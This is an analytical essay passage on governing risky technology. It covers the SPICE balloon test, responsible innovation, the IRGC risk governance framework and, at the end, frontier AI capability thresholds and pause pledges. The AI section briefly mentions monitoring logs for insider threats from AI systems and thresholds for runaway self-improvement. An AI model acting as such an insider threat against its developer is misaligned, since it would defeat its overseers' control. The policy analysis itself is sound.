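The best-known attempt to do this concerned a British geoengineering project. In 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) held a workshop at which scientists devised geoengineering projects, and it awarded £1.6 million to one of them, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by throwing up particles that reflect sunlight. The SPICE team, drawn from several universities and an aerospace company, wanted to know whether people could do the same deliberately.

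Most of the work took place at desks and in laboratories, but the team also planned an outdoor test at an air base in Norfolk. It would raise a helium balloon on a one-kilometre hose and pump 150 litres of pure water, about two bathfuls, up the hose. The team wanted to learn how a balloon and its tether behave in the wind, at a twentieth of the full scale.

Early in 2011 the research councils asked Owen to help them decide whether the test should go ahead. Owen adapted the stage gate, a device from business in which a project halts at set points until reviewers let it proceed. A panel met the SPICE team in June 2011. Stilgoe and colleagues describe the five criteria that the team had to meet:

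1. It had identified the risks, was managing them, and could show that they were acceptable.
2. It was complying with the relevant regulations.
3. It had plans to communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
4. It had described the possible applications and impacts, and had arranged to review them.
5. It had ways of finding out what the public and interested groups thought.

The test posed little difficulty on the first two criteria, which are all an ordinary safety review would have covered. Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, found it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment". Critics were worried about what the hose was for, rather than about the water. In September, after the team announced that it would fly the balloon in October, campaigners led by the ETC Group, a technology watchdog, wrote to the climate minister. Geoengineering Monitor's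 *SPICE put on ice* (2011) lists Friends of the Earth among the signatories. They argued that the test would breach an international decision against large-scale geoengineering experiments and weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations.

On 29 September EPSRC postponed the test until the spring "to allow time for more engagement with stakeholders" (Fecht, *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed Until Spring*, 2011). The next day, Watson wrote in a blog post that the panel had recommended the delay and that the SPICE team supported it (*Testbed delay*, The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011). The campaigners' letter had reached the minister that week and may have added to the pressure.

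Watson announced the test's cancellation in May 2012, in a statement collected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012). Watson stressed that this was a personal account of the reasons, though all the partners had agreed to the decision. One reason was the lack of international rules for geoengineering, which in Watson's view made even a harmless demonstration "somewhat premature". Many colleagues disagreed, arguing that aircraft that could carry sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere already exist and that a balloon would not make anything new possible.

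Watson also cited a patent application that Peter Davidson, a consultant, and two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, had filed for a balloon system for spreading particles before anyone proposed SPICE. Hunt was one of the SPICE investigators, and Davidson had been a mentor at the 2010 workshop, where mentors recommended which projects to fund. According to Cressey, in *Canceled*, Davidson stayed out of the workshop's discussions of SPICE and told EPSRC about the possible patent before it approved the project. Cressey adds that nobody suggested any of them had acted improperly. But the rest of the team learned the details only a year into the project, and many members were uncomfortable because SPICE had promised not to profit from its results. Hunt replied that engineers routinely protect their inventions and that any income would go to charities.

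The last reason was that discussing the patent and the missing rules would take too long for the test to still be useful to the project. Postponing it again therefore amounted to cancelling it.

Later accounts differ on why the project was cancelled. SRM360's *SPICE*, an entry in a list of outdoor experiments, attributes the cancellation to concerns about conflicts of interest. The University of Exeter quotes a letter from EPSRC stating that the team cancelled "in part" because of the reviews under the responsible innovation framework. The evidence that the framework had an effect is much stronger for the postponement than for the cancellation. Without the panel, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, since the water endangered nobody. The patent was a separate problem that predated the panel, and Watson does not credit the panel with finding it.

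The two causes reinforced each other. The delay kept the balloon on the ground while the patent became known, and the patent then gave everyone more to discuss. But the patent cannot explain everything, because the panel had still not cleared the test by May 2012. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who had directed the workshop, thought the lack of clearance alone was sufficient reason to postpone the test.

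SPICE was an easy case in some ways. The team cooperated, the test was small, and most of the project carried on. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, regretted losing the results but called the balloon "an optional extra". The engineers had already designed their experiment by the time the panel met, and Owen and colleagues concluded that reviewers should take part from the moment a funder conceives a programme.

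### When has a panel heard enough?

A risk assessor can stop once the estimate falls below the limit, but a panel on responsible innovation can always consult another group or imagine another future. The resulting delay can end a project. Explaining the cancellation, Hunt complained that EPSRC had "taken a very long time and we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Nobody had refused permission for the test, but a project with a fixed grant loses something with every month of delay, so an opponent could defeat it by asking for more discussion.

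Advocates can point out that the last three criteria of the SPICE stage gate required plans, descriptions and arrangements, which a panel can check, and did not require everybody to agree. Risk regulators' stopping points are also less clear than they appear. Analysts can always order another study, and HSE has no formula for deciding when a safeguard becomes grossly disproportionate.

This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. An operator arguing with HSE at least knows that the argument will be about the cost of the safeguard and the deaths it would prevent. Cox recalled that the SPICE test had to wait for "sufficient" public consultation, which lets the people running the gate decide how long to wait. A funder could set a deadline for a panel's decision and announce in advance what will happen if the panel misses it. The four dimensions do not determine what that default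 should be. If the default is to let the balloon fly, critics have to organise before the deadline, and if the default is to keep it grounded, the funder has adopted something close to the strong precautionary rule that Sunstein attacked.

### Choosing between good purposes

HSE can compare two safety rules because it measures both in deaths prevented per pound. Responsible innovation has no such common unit, and the purposes it brings into discussion often conflict. Owen and colleagues concede that some of the aims on von Schomberg's list directly oppose one another. The environmental group WWF would favour innovations that restore ecosystems and separate growth from the use of natural resources, whereas a finance ministry might put jobs first. The treaties endorse both aims but don't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

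Owen and colleagues reply that the choice is political, and that inclusive deliberation is the right way to make it. Their argument has some merit. HSE's comparison works only because everyone has agreed that the purpose is to prevent deaths, and a research council with a budget to divide has no such agreement. The council could convert every benefit into money, but it would still have to choose the weights, which is the same political choice in a form fewer people can follow.

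Deliberation does not guarantee a ranking either, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. A funder might, for example, invite three equally large groups to rank dementia care, flood defence and better batteries.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Dementia care | Flood defence | Batteries |
| Coastal residents | Flood defence | Batteries | Dementia care |
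| Manufacturers | Batteries | Dementia care | Flood defence |

Of three groups, two prefer dementia care to flood defence, two prefer flood defence to batteries, and two prefer batteries to dementia care. Whichever option the funder chooses, two of the three groups would have preferred another. Advocates hope the groups will change their minds after talking, and they might. If they do not, somebody still has to decide, and the discussion will mainly have made the reasons public.

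### Scientists and companies

Many scientists fear that public participation would let people with no interest in a subject veto research whose value nobody can yet see. Owen and colleagues acknowledge a tension with scientific freedom but regard it as an old one. Funders in many countries already ask even curiosity-driven researchers to describe the economic and social impact of their work, so scientists who take public money don't choose their direction entirely freely. Raman adds that the process could speed up innovation as well as slow or redirect it.

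Raman was replying to a colleague, Brigitte Nerlich, who worried that responsible innovation might become either a box-ticking exercise or a powerful machine that alienates scientists. Which outcome is more likely seems to depend on the stage of the research. Number theorists asked to foresee the social effects of a theorem would mostly make things up. The case for outside questions is much stronger when researchers want to move from a computer model to an airfield, which is when SPICE faced its gate. Owen and colleagues leave open how early in research the public should be involved.

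Responsible innovation is harder to apply to companies. EPSRC could hold the balloon back because, as Hunt put it, "It's their money". An inventor with private money would not have needed its approval. A company that pauses to consult may also lose its market to a rival that does not, and transparency would require it to share knowledge it hopes to profit from. Hunt made a similar point about governments, arguing that geoengineering is likely to be so cheap that somebody will try it, with or without agreed rules, and that careful researchers should be ahead of them.

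Advocates answer that companies already involve users in designing products, and that the stage gate itself came from business. The framework has also reached some companies. The University of Exeter reports that Britain's Technology Strategy Board, a public agency that funded business innovation, used responsible innovation as a criterion in a 2012 competition for companies working on synthetic biology. Researchers also tried the approach with a team developing new financial products at Fidelity, an investment company. But the synthetic biology companies wanted public money, and Fidelity could stop at any time. Involving users is no substitute either, because companies consult the people who might buy their products, so the drone company would hear from its customers on the hill but never from the couriers.

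Raman's own criticism is similar. Advocates write about sharing responsibility across the innovation system, but in practice the duties have fallen on researchers, who have the least control over what happens after a technology leaves the laboratory. Raman wants to connect responsible innovation to policies that also bind governments and corporations. This would mean relying on the same regulators whose slowness to act prompted the case for responsible innovation, but giving them wider duties and involving them earlier.

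### Ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*

The approach has spread quickly among funders and scholars. EPSRC made it part of its research policy in 2013 and built it into its call for new centres to train doctoral students. In an editorial, *Responsible innovation scholarship*, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed just over 300 articles that the field's main journal had published since its launch in 2014. They have helped to run the journal, so they are hardly neutral, but they do not hide the field's disagreements. Contributors have written about projects in Africa, Asia, Australia and South America as well as Europe and North America. Some have criticised their colleagues for neglecting politics, or for assuming that every country is a liberal democracy.

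Fisher and colleagues list more than sixty concepts and frameworks that scholars have used under the heading of responsible innovation, including citizen science, corporate social responsibility, privacy by design and even the precautionary principle. The editors welcome this variety and decline to tie the term to any one of them. Scholars may benefit from that openness, but it makes the term a weak commitment. A company that announces a policy of responsible innovation could mean a citizens' jury with the power to stop a product, or a paragraph in its annual report. Nerlich warned in 2014 that the phrase might become a buzzword that people could endorse without explaining what they meant.

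Fisher and colleagues sorted the articles by style of scholarship, such as theoretical argument, empirical observation and direct work with researchers, and did not set out to measure results. The standard that Owen and colleagues set in 2012 was whether innovation "looks different in response". To judge that, somebody would have to go back to the projects, as people have done with SPICE, and find out what changed in laboratories and companies, and why.

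## The case for combining them: the International Risk Governance Council framework

The best-known attempt to combine the two approaches came from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation that advises governments and companies. In 2005 it published a framework meant to keep the calculations used in risk assessment and add the wider discussion that advocates of responsible innovation want.

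The idea had an American forerunner in *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Research Council report edited by Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg. The Council's earlier Red Book had made risk characterisation the last of four steps, and the 1996 committee thought this left the most important discussion until too late. In the town with solvent in its well, for example, the assessors might report a cancer risk of one in 100,000 to residents who wanted to know about miscarriages. The committee therefore recommended an "analytic-deliberative process", in which experts' analysis alternates with discussion with the people affected, starting when the problem is first formulated. It also advised officials to begin with a provisional diagnosis of each decision, which IRGC later developed into a system, so that they would not spend the same effort on a routine permit as on a national controversy.

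### From framing to management

Ortwin Renn, a sociologist at the University of Stuttgart, wrote the 2005 text, which reappeared in a collection as *White Paper on Risk Governance* (Renn, 2008). IRGC's revised introduction (2017) keeps the same stages.

The framework begins with pre-assessment, in which officials, companies and affected groups establish what the problem is. In Renn's example of food, consumers may regard every artificial additive as a risk, manufacturers may worry about germs that multiply because customers store food badly, and environmental groups may object to industrial farming. An agency that only sent toxicologists to test additives would adopt the consumers' question without noticing the others. At this stage, officials also look for early warnings and agree on scientific conventions, such as whether to extrapolate in a straight line from the effects of high doses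 to those of low ones.

In the next stage, appraisal, natural scientists and engineers estimate the physical harm, much as the Red Book committee described. Social scientists and economists then carry out a *concern assessment*, using surveys, focus groups and hearings to learn what people associate with the risk and what its economic and political effects might be.

In Renn's view, anyone may raise a concern about a risk, but how far an activity affects the things people care about is mainly a question for those who can measure it. Neighbours of a chemical plant, for example, could insist that the assessors study asthma as well as deaths, but the assessors would estimate how much asthma the plant causes. Economists have no standing to dismiss a preference such as accepting more risk when one is in control. Renn rejects both the view that officials need only correct the public's mistaken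 perceptions and the opposite view, that a scientific estimate is one story among several and has to be negotiated with the rest.

Concern assessment is still largely a study of the public by experts. Renn thinks involving people directly at this stage is desirable only if they have knowledge that would improve the assessment. He also wants assessors to estimate an activity's "social mobilisation potential", meaning how likely it is to provoke protest. A minister could use that estimate to change the plan or to prepare for the protesters, and the second use is close to the motive that Owen and colleagues distrusted in Brussels.

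After appraisal, somebody has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. These terms mean roughly what they mean to HSE, but Renn divides the judgement into two parts. Scientists first summarise the evidence and what remains unknown. Risk managers then evaluate the risk by applying society's values, and they may consider whether anyone needs the technology, whether a substitute exists and how the technology would affect quality of life. Regulators need not set the thresholds alone. Some Swiss cantons held round tables at which industry, officials, environmentalists and neighbours tried to agree on them.

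Managers can avoid a risk, reduce it, pass it on through insurance, or knowingly keep it. Renn recommends that they compare these options for fairness and public acceptance as well as effectiveness and cost, then monitor the results and reassess the risk if necessary.

Communication is part of every stage of the framework. IRGC illustrates the need for it with the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy. Six days before the earthquake, members of a national commission on major risks met local officials, who hoped for reassurance after weeks of small tremors. The scientists explained how uncertain the evidence was, but the authorities told residents to stay calm because no major earthquake was imminent. A court convicted the commission members of manslaughter, but higher courts later cleared the scientists.

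### Four kinds of problem

Renn combines calculation and debate mainly by sorting problems according to what makes them hard. The classes describe the state of knowledge about a risk, not its size. Car accidents kill many people, but Renn calls them a simple risk because their causes are obvious and hardly anyone disputes that they are bad.

| Class | Source of the difficulty | Examples | Who joins the discussion | How managers respond |
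|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little: causes are clear and values agreed | Car accidents, regular floods | Officials and directly affected groups | Standard rules, comparison of costs and benefits |
| Complex | Many causes interact and experts disagree about effects | Large chemical plants, mixtures of toxic substances | Outside experts as well | Better models, safety margins, backup systems |
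| Uncertain | Evidence cannot support a reliable estimate | Terrorism, long-term effects of releasing modified species | Industry and other affected groups as well | Small reversible steps, preparation for surprises |
| Ambiguous | People disagree about what the evidence means or what matters | Nuclear power, passive smoking | The general public as well | Open debate in search of common values |

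For risks classed as complex, experts try to settle their differences about the facts, and managers allow for whatever remains unsettled. Renn mentions safety factors of 10 to 100 for workers and 100 to 1,000 for the public. For example, if a dose of 100 milligrams seems harmless in tests, the public limit would be between 0.1 and 1 milligram.

The uncertain class is wider than Stirling's category of the same name because it includes ignorance. For risks in this class, more research may not produce a usable estimate of the risk, so those with a stake in the decision have to agree on how cautious to be. Renn replaces the question of how safe is safe enough with "how much uncertainty and ignorance are the main actors willing to accept" in return for a benefit. Managers would then proceed in steps that they can stop or reverse, much as Collingridge advised.

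Ambiguity can be interpretative or normative. Scientists may agree that electromagnetic radiation increases brain activity but disagree about whether this counts as harm. Renn calls this interpretative ambiguity. In normative ambiguity, people agree on the facts but disagree about what to tolerate. The statistics on bicycle helmets are fairly clear, for instance, but some countries let cyclists choose whether to wear one and others do not. More research on head injuries would not settle that disagreement, so Renn recommends citizens' juries, consensus conferences and similar forums.

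Renn describes these classes as ideal cases, and IRGC adds that most real risks combine several of them and can move from one to another over time.

### Nanotechnology, stage by stage

In 2006 the council applied the framework to nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). This account comes from *Nanotechnology Risk Governance* by Roco and Renn (2018), two leaders of the project. Mike Roco worked at the US National Science Foundation.

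Materials can behave differently at this scale, partly because finely divided matter has far more surface on which to react. A cube one centimetre across has a surface area of six square centimetres. If it is cut into cubes ten nanometres across, their total surface area is 600 square metres, more than two tennis courts.

In pre-assessment, the project group concluded that nanotechnology was too varied to treat as one problem. It divided four generations of products into two frames. Frame 1 covers the first generation, passive materials such as coatings and the particles in cosmetics, whose properties stay much the same in use. Frame 2 covers the later generations, including cancer drugs that change their state inside the body, artificial organs built up from the nanoscale, and molecules designed to assemble themselves. Most of these did not exist in 2006. The group wanted to keep fear of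 one application from spreading to others that had nothing in common with it except the name "nanotechnology".

The two frames led to different appraisals. For Frame 1, scientists could test real materials. Studies had shown that large doses of very small particles could inflame cells even when the material itself was not toxic, and that some particles could travel along nerves into the brain. Fine powders also ignited more easily. But assessors knew little about how much of these materials workers and consumers took in, so they could not complete the exposure step that the Red Book's calculation requires.

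The group had little to test for Frame 2 and relied mainly on concern assessment. People were worried about devices that might control the brain, parents choosing a child's sex or eye colour, and tiny military surveillance aircraft being sold to the public. Surveys suggested that the public worried more about misuse and growing inequality than about any particular product, and was deeply suspicious of industry's motives.

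At the evaluation stage, the group classed most natural nanomaterials as acceptable, some engineered ones as tolerable if makers reduced the risk, and explosive ones as intolerable. It put brain modification in a fourth category, "not defined", so the three main categories did not cover the case where people disagreed most about the technology's purpose.

To manage Frame 1 risks, the group recommended standard toxicity tests, exposure monitoring and protective equipment. Since no country had laws written for nanotechnology, it proposed voluntary international codes as the quickest protection until formal rules were in place. For Frame 2, it proposed scenario exercises, regular reviews of institutions, and forums where people could discuss what they wanted future technologies to do before anyone developed them. Citizens' panels might even draft laws against misuse.

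The communication plan combined openness with persuasion. Companies and agencies would publish test results and label products, and a wider debate would consider which applications were desirable. But Roco and Renn also suggest that the main message of that debate should be that the problem lies in controversial uses, not in nanotechnology itself. The organisers would therefore have taken a position before hearing from anyone who objected to the whole direction of the research.

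In July 2006 the council presented the report to regulators, companies, scientists and campaign groups at a conference in Switzerland. Most participants found the two frames useful, although some thought them hard to explain to the public. Many believed that Frame 1 products already raised ethical and social questions, and that the public should therefore have the same part in discussing both frames. Campaign groups wanted more attention to military uses and to poor countries. A few participants rejected the division, either because it left out broad social and economic questions or because it gave too much weight to gaps in knowledge.

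### Why divide the work?

Renn uses his classes to give each group the questions it can help to answer. Citizens would have little to add on the thickness of a pressure vessel, and toxicologists have no special authority on whether parents should choose their children's eye colour. Renn also urges organisers to treat participants' time as scarce. A government takes thousands of decisions about risk every year, and people would soon stop taking part if it called a citizens' jury for each one.

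If the drone city used this system, its engineers would deal with batteries that fail in frost. A new model with few flights behind it would first fly over the lake, on terms agreed with the company and the people nearby. The council could then keep its public meetings for discussing whether noodle delivery justifies the noise, and the people there would have the engineers' injury figures.

Calculation and debate can also improve each other. IRGC's example is the North Sea herring fishery, which collapsed in 1975 after regulators ignored signs of falling stocks. When stocks fell again in 1995, regulators combined scientific estimates with a study of what fishermen and the industry stood to lose, and involved both groups in the decision to impose quotas. The stock had recovered by 2003 without a closure. But the regulators had also learned from the first collapse, and they acted ten years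 before the framework existed, so the case supports combining calculation and debate more than it supports the framework's four classes.

Renn does not promise that discussion will produce agreement. He reports evidence that participants in well-run local processes come to trust one another and the decision, but he expects this to be much harder on global subjects. Including more interests also makes it harder to reach a conclusion. He therefore wants a clear connection between the participants' discussion and the officials who decide, which is close to what Owen and colleagues meant by responsiveness.

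### Who sorts the problems?

The division of labour depends on classifying each problem correctly, and the people in a dispute often disagree about how to do so. A company usually wants its product classed as complex, because the discussion then stays among experts, while its opponents want it classed as ambiguous. Whoever chooses the class therefore has a large influence on who is heard.

Renn has a screening board decide which sort of risk a problem is. The board consists of assessors, risk managers and "key stakeholders" such as industry, campaign groups and other agencies. It meets before the assessment starts, and the public joins the discussion only if the board decides that the problem is ambiguous. The foreword to the European Commission's *Goverscience seminar on inclusive risk governance* (2009) includes the remark that "defining risk is an expression of power", which applies just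 as well to the board's decision.

Renn anticipates the difficulty and advises officials to revisit risks that look simple, because they often turn out not to be, and any classification can change as evidence arrives. If the board cannot agree, it can fall back on a worst-case analysis of whether people could detect harm early and remove its source. That is sensible when the dispute is about safety, but it doesn't address objections to the purpose of a product that everyone considers safe.

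The board could instead treat serious opposition as proof of ambiguity. This would fit Renn's definition, but any determined group could then force a public debate on any product. The government would lose the savings that made the scheme attractive. A city could require a certain number of signatures, but somebody would have to choose the number.

The Dutch scholar Marjolein van Asselt has criticised the scheme for tying each kind of risk too rigidly to one kind of discussion. Renn accepts that it is very simplified and offers it as general orientation. The participants in Switzerland had a similar complaint when they asked for the same public involvement in both frames. A sunscreen can raise a technical question about particles and a political one about who profits from keeping test results secret, and a board that assigned it to the experts would deal with only the technical question.

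### Where the purpose comes in

Advocates of responsible innovation would also object to starting from "a risk", but Renn addresses this in the white paper. He writes that people take risks for a purpose, and that managers may change what people want so that nobody creates the hazard. Social need is one of the considerations at the evaluation stage. In an ambiguous case, participants begin by asking whether they face a risk problem at all or a choice about lifestyles and the future.

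But evaluation comes after the appraisal, when experts have already spent time and money measuring a particular product. Renn also thinks the full procedure is necessary only if people disagree about whether the risk is tolerable. A technology that is safe and uncontroversial but has no useful purpose would pass without anyone asking what it was for. If someone did ask early on, social scientists would probably record the question as a concern.

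IRGC moved some way towards the critics in 2017. Its pre-assessment questions cover opportunities as well as risks, and the power relations between the groups involved, but the same text states that the framework concentrates on the negative and unintended consequences of a risk. A possible reason for not going further had come up in 2006, when many participants wanted more attention to the benefits of nanotechnology but some warned that this might make it difficult to keep the focus on risk.

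### The cost in time

Industry and regulators worry that concern assessments, screening boards and round tables will hold up useful products. The council lists "paralysis by analysis" and involving too many people in trivial decisions among the ways governance can fail. The framework's risk classes help prevent both by giving simple risks a shorter process.

Leaving people out of decisions can also cause delays. Companies that wanted to test hydraulic fracturing for gas in Germany underestimated the importance of the communities near their sites. Residents mobilised against the pilot projects between 2014 and 2016, and the companies cancelled them. Consultation might have saved the projects or ended them sooner and at lower cost, and either would have been better for the companies. Some opponents of gas drilling, however, would have refused any terms.

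For fast-moving technologies, the council recommends *planned adaptive regulation*. Regulators issue a rule with a date for its review, monitor how it works, and pay for research into the questions they could not answer at the start. The European Medicines Agency has licensed some new drugs in this way, and the United States has long used the method for air quality standards. Regulators can make the first decision sooner because they do not have to wait for complete evidence. The council admits that regulators still seldom combine all three parts. A company that has built a factory under the first rule will also have strong reason to resist a stricter second one.

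### Who has used it?

Regulatory Frontlines' blog post *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(3)* (2019) found that officials had apparently tried risk-based regulation in every area of government. It included the council's framework in a survey of frameworks that scholars regard as good practice or that dominate in some parts of the world. There is less evidence that regulators follow this particular framework.

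The council's 2017 list of users consists mostly of organisations that borrowed its concepts. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff credited its documents with providing background and basic ideas for a 2016 manual on military risk. The Department of Homeland Security used its definitions to check a glossary, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the framework in a 2012 proposal for reforming its own rules. The Health Council of the Netherlands went further in 2006, judging the framework close to Dutch practice and suitable for nanotechnology. A research project funded by the European Union adapted the framework to the needs of the European Food Safety Authority. None of these entries describes an agency that sorted its problems into the four classes and compared the results with those of its old procedure, which would be the most useful evidence for or against the scheme.

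The 2017 text also includes a worked example on automated cars, which the council based on a workshop. The pre-assessment begins with why some groups want autonomous driving and for what benefits, the sort of question an advocate of responsible innovation would ask. The concern assessment is much thinner. It reports that surveys found most people generally in favour, that some would rather not use such cars themselves, and that attitudes were changing quickly. At the evaluation stage, the council expects the decision to depend heavily on when authorities and individuals will consider the cars safe enough for public roads.

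## Capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policy

Frontier AI developers have largely set the limits for their own products, whereas authorities can keep autonomous cars off public roads until they consider them safe enough. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to name thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The companies could define a threshold by what a model can do or by how much risk it poses. Most chose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their policies require stated safeguards or a halt.

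### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would go through four steps.

1. It describes the dangerous ability. Anthropic's description is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
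2. It tests the model. Testers might set novices a series of planning problems, let half of them use the model, and compare the answers.
3. It compares the results with the threshold and leaves a margin, because the tests may have missed something.
4. If the model has the ability, the developer adds safeguards before going further. These include filters that block dangerous requests, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer cannot add them in time, it stops.

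Testers can easily underestimate a model's capabilities. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that some tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, it had also not designed its tests to leave the sixfold safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because its methods could not support a precise one.

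The fourth step gave the early policies their force. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy in 2023 committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if either its abilities were far enough below the threshold or the company had added the stronger safeguards and tested the model again. Outsiders could therefore know in advance what should happen.

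### One threshold in three policies

A threshold for a model's ability to do AI research is harder to define than one for weapons. Developers want one because a model that greatly speeds up AI research could bring on every other dangerous ability sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared for it.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, observed or expected, would also cross it, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

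Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled when developers make that gain in one year. Researchers would have to become far more than twice as productive to achieve this, because if computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, which would normally take three years (3 × 3 × 3).

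OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the same danger differently. The table uses the versions they published in 2025.

| Policy | What crosses the threshold for AI research | What the developer undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "High": the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": it is a superhuman research scientist, or it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running | Strong security at High; a halt to further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
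| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | The model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, or it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost | Tighter security for the weights, and a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | The models could replace all its research staff, or the pace of progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation | Its own plans for security, monitoring and testing; stronger measures as recommendations to the whole industry |

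A company could thus pass Anthropic's threshold while remaining well short of OpenAI's upper threshold, "Critical". If the pace of progress doubled, a new generation of models would take about half the usual time, whereas "Critical" requires that time to fall to a fifth.

Anthropic has also rewritten its definition several times. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive staff. In April Anthropic settled on faster progress. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each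 revision has a sensible reason, but a company that keeps revising a limit while its products approach it will struggle to persuade outsiders that the limit binds it.

The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For the AI-research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from insiders, whether human or AI. It also plans unconventional security projects and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It recommends that all frontier developers argue convincingly that neither a team backed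 by a leading state nor the company's own chief executive could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

Supporters of the change can say that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The warning was honest, but it also meant that Anthropic could drop the pledge during a race between rivals, when people most wanted it to hold.

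### Abilities or probabilities?

Regulators of airliners and nuclear plants usually state how much risk they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes that approach from the one AI companies have taken. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

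Koessler and colleagues think that, in principle, risk thresholds are the better guide, and that companies should use them to set capability thresholds. Suppose a government decides that AI may add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a major biological attack. Ten groups are trying to carry one out, and without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. A new model raises this to 1 in 1,000 for any group that can use it freely. If all ten can, the model adds about 9 in 1,000 to the yearly risk, nine times the limit. If filters deny useful help to nine of the ten groups, it adds 0.9 in 1,000, just inside the limit. The government can then require filters that stop nine groups in ten for any model that makes an attack ten times as likely to succeed.

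If 100 groups are trying, however, the same model with the same filters again adds nine chances in 1,000. By testing the model, the developer can measure how much it helps a novice and how often people get past its filters, but not how many groups exist, how determined they are or how likely they were to succeed without the model.

Developers favor capability thresholds mainly because they can measure an ability before they release a model, whereas nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a probability. A developer that had to prove a probability before acting might either wait for the first attack or invent a number. Koessler and colleagues accept this argument for now. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and give risk thresholds a larger role as risk estimates improve.

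They also list difficulties that better data would not remove. A company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Frontier models have many uses, good and bad, so someone has to decide how much benefit justifies how much danger, and how much weight to give the cost of safeguards. Even so, Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating a limit. A limit makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, helps the company spend its safety budget consistently, and lets it replace a poor safeguard with a better one.

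Capability thresholds rest on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, even though they state no probability. A company that promises filters once a model can "significantly" help an amateur has decided to tolerate both the help a model gives below that point and the risk left after filtering. Unless the company states how much risk it will tolerate, outsiders cannot tell whether it put the threshold in the right place. Aviation authorities, by contrast, wrote down their arbitrary assumption of a hundred possible failures, so engineers can criticise it.

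Some laws also use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider this measure useful only as a first filter, since computation is easy to count but is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

### Marginal risk

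A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other systems already pose, as distinct from its absolute risk. If a rival developer already offers a model that helps amateurs make weapons, a second model with the same ability may add little danger.

Anthropic's main argument for ending its pause pledge was that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Sunstein's demand that regulators count the harms of refusal applies here, since a pause also causes harm.

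When a release is judged by how much it adds to existing risk, the baseline rises with each release that adds some. Suppose every developer accepts a release that raises the existing risk of catastrophe by no more than a tenth. Ten releases in a row could each meet that rule and together raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1 to the power of 10), without any company breaking its own standard. The American nuclear safety goal is also a comparison, but with the ordinary risk of accidental death, which barely changes when one utility builds a bad reactor. An AI company that compares itself with its rivals has a baseline that rises when they release riskier models.

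The argument also holds for each company only if the others will continue regardless of what it does. When several companies make the argument at once, each treats the others' refusal to stop as evidence that stopping is pointless. A company that thinks its example or lobbying might slow the others has less reason to treat the baseline as fixed.

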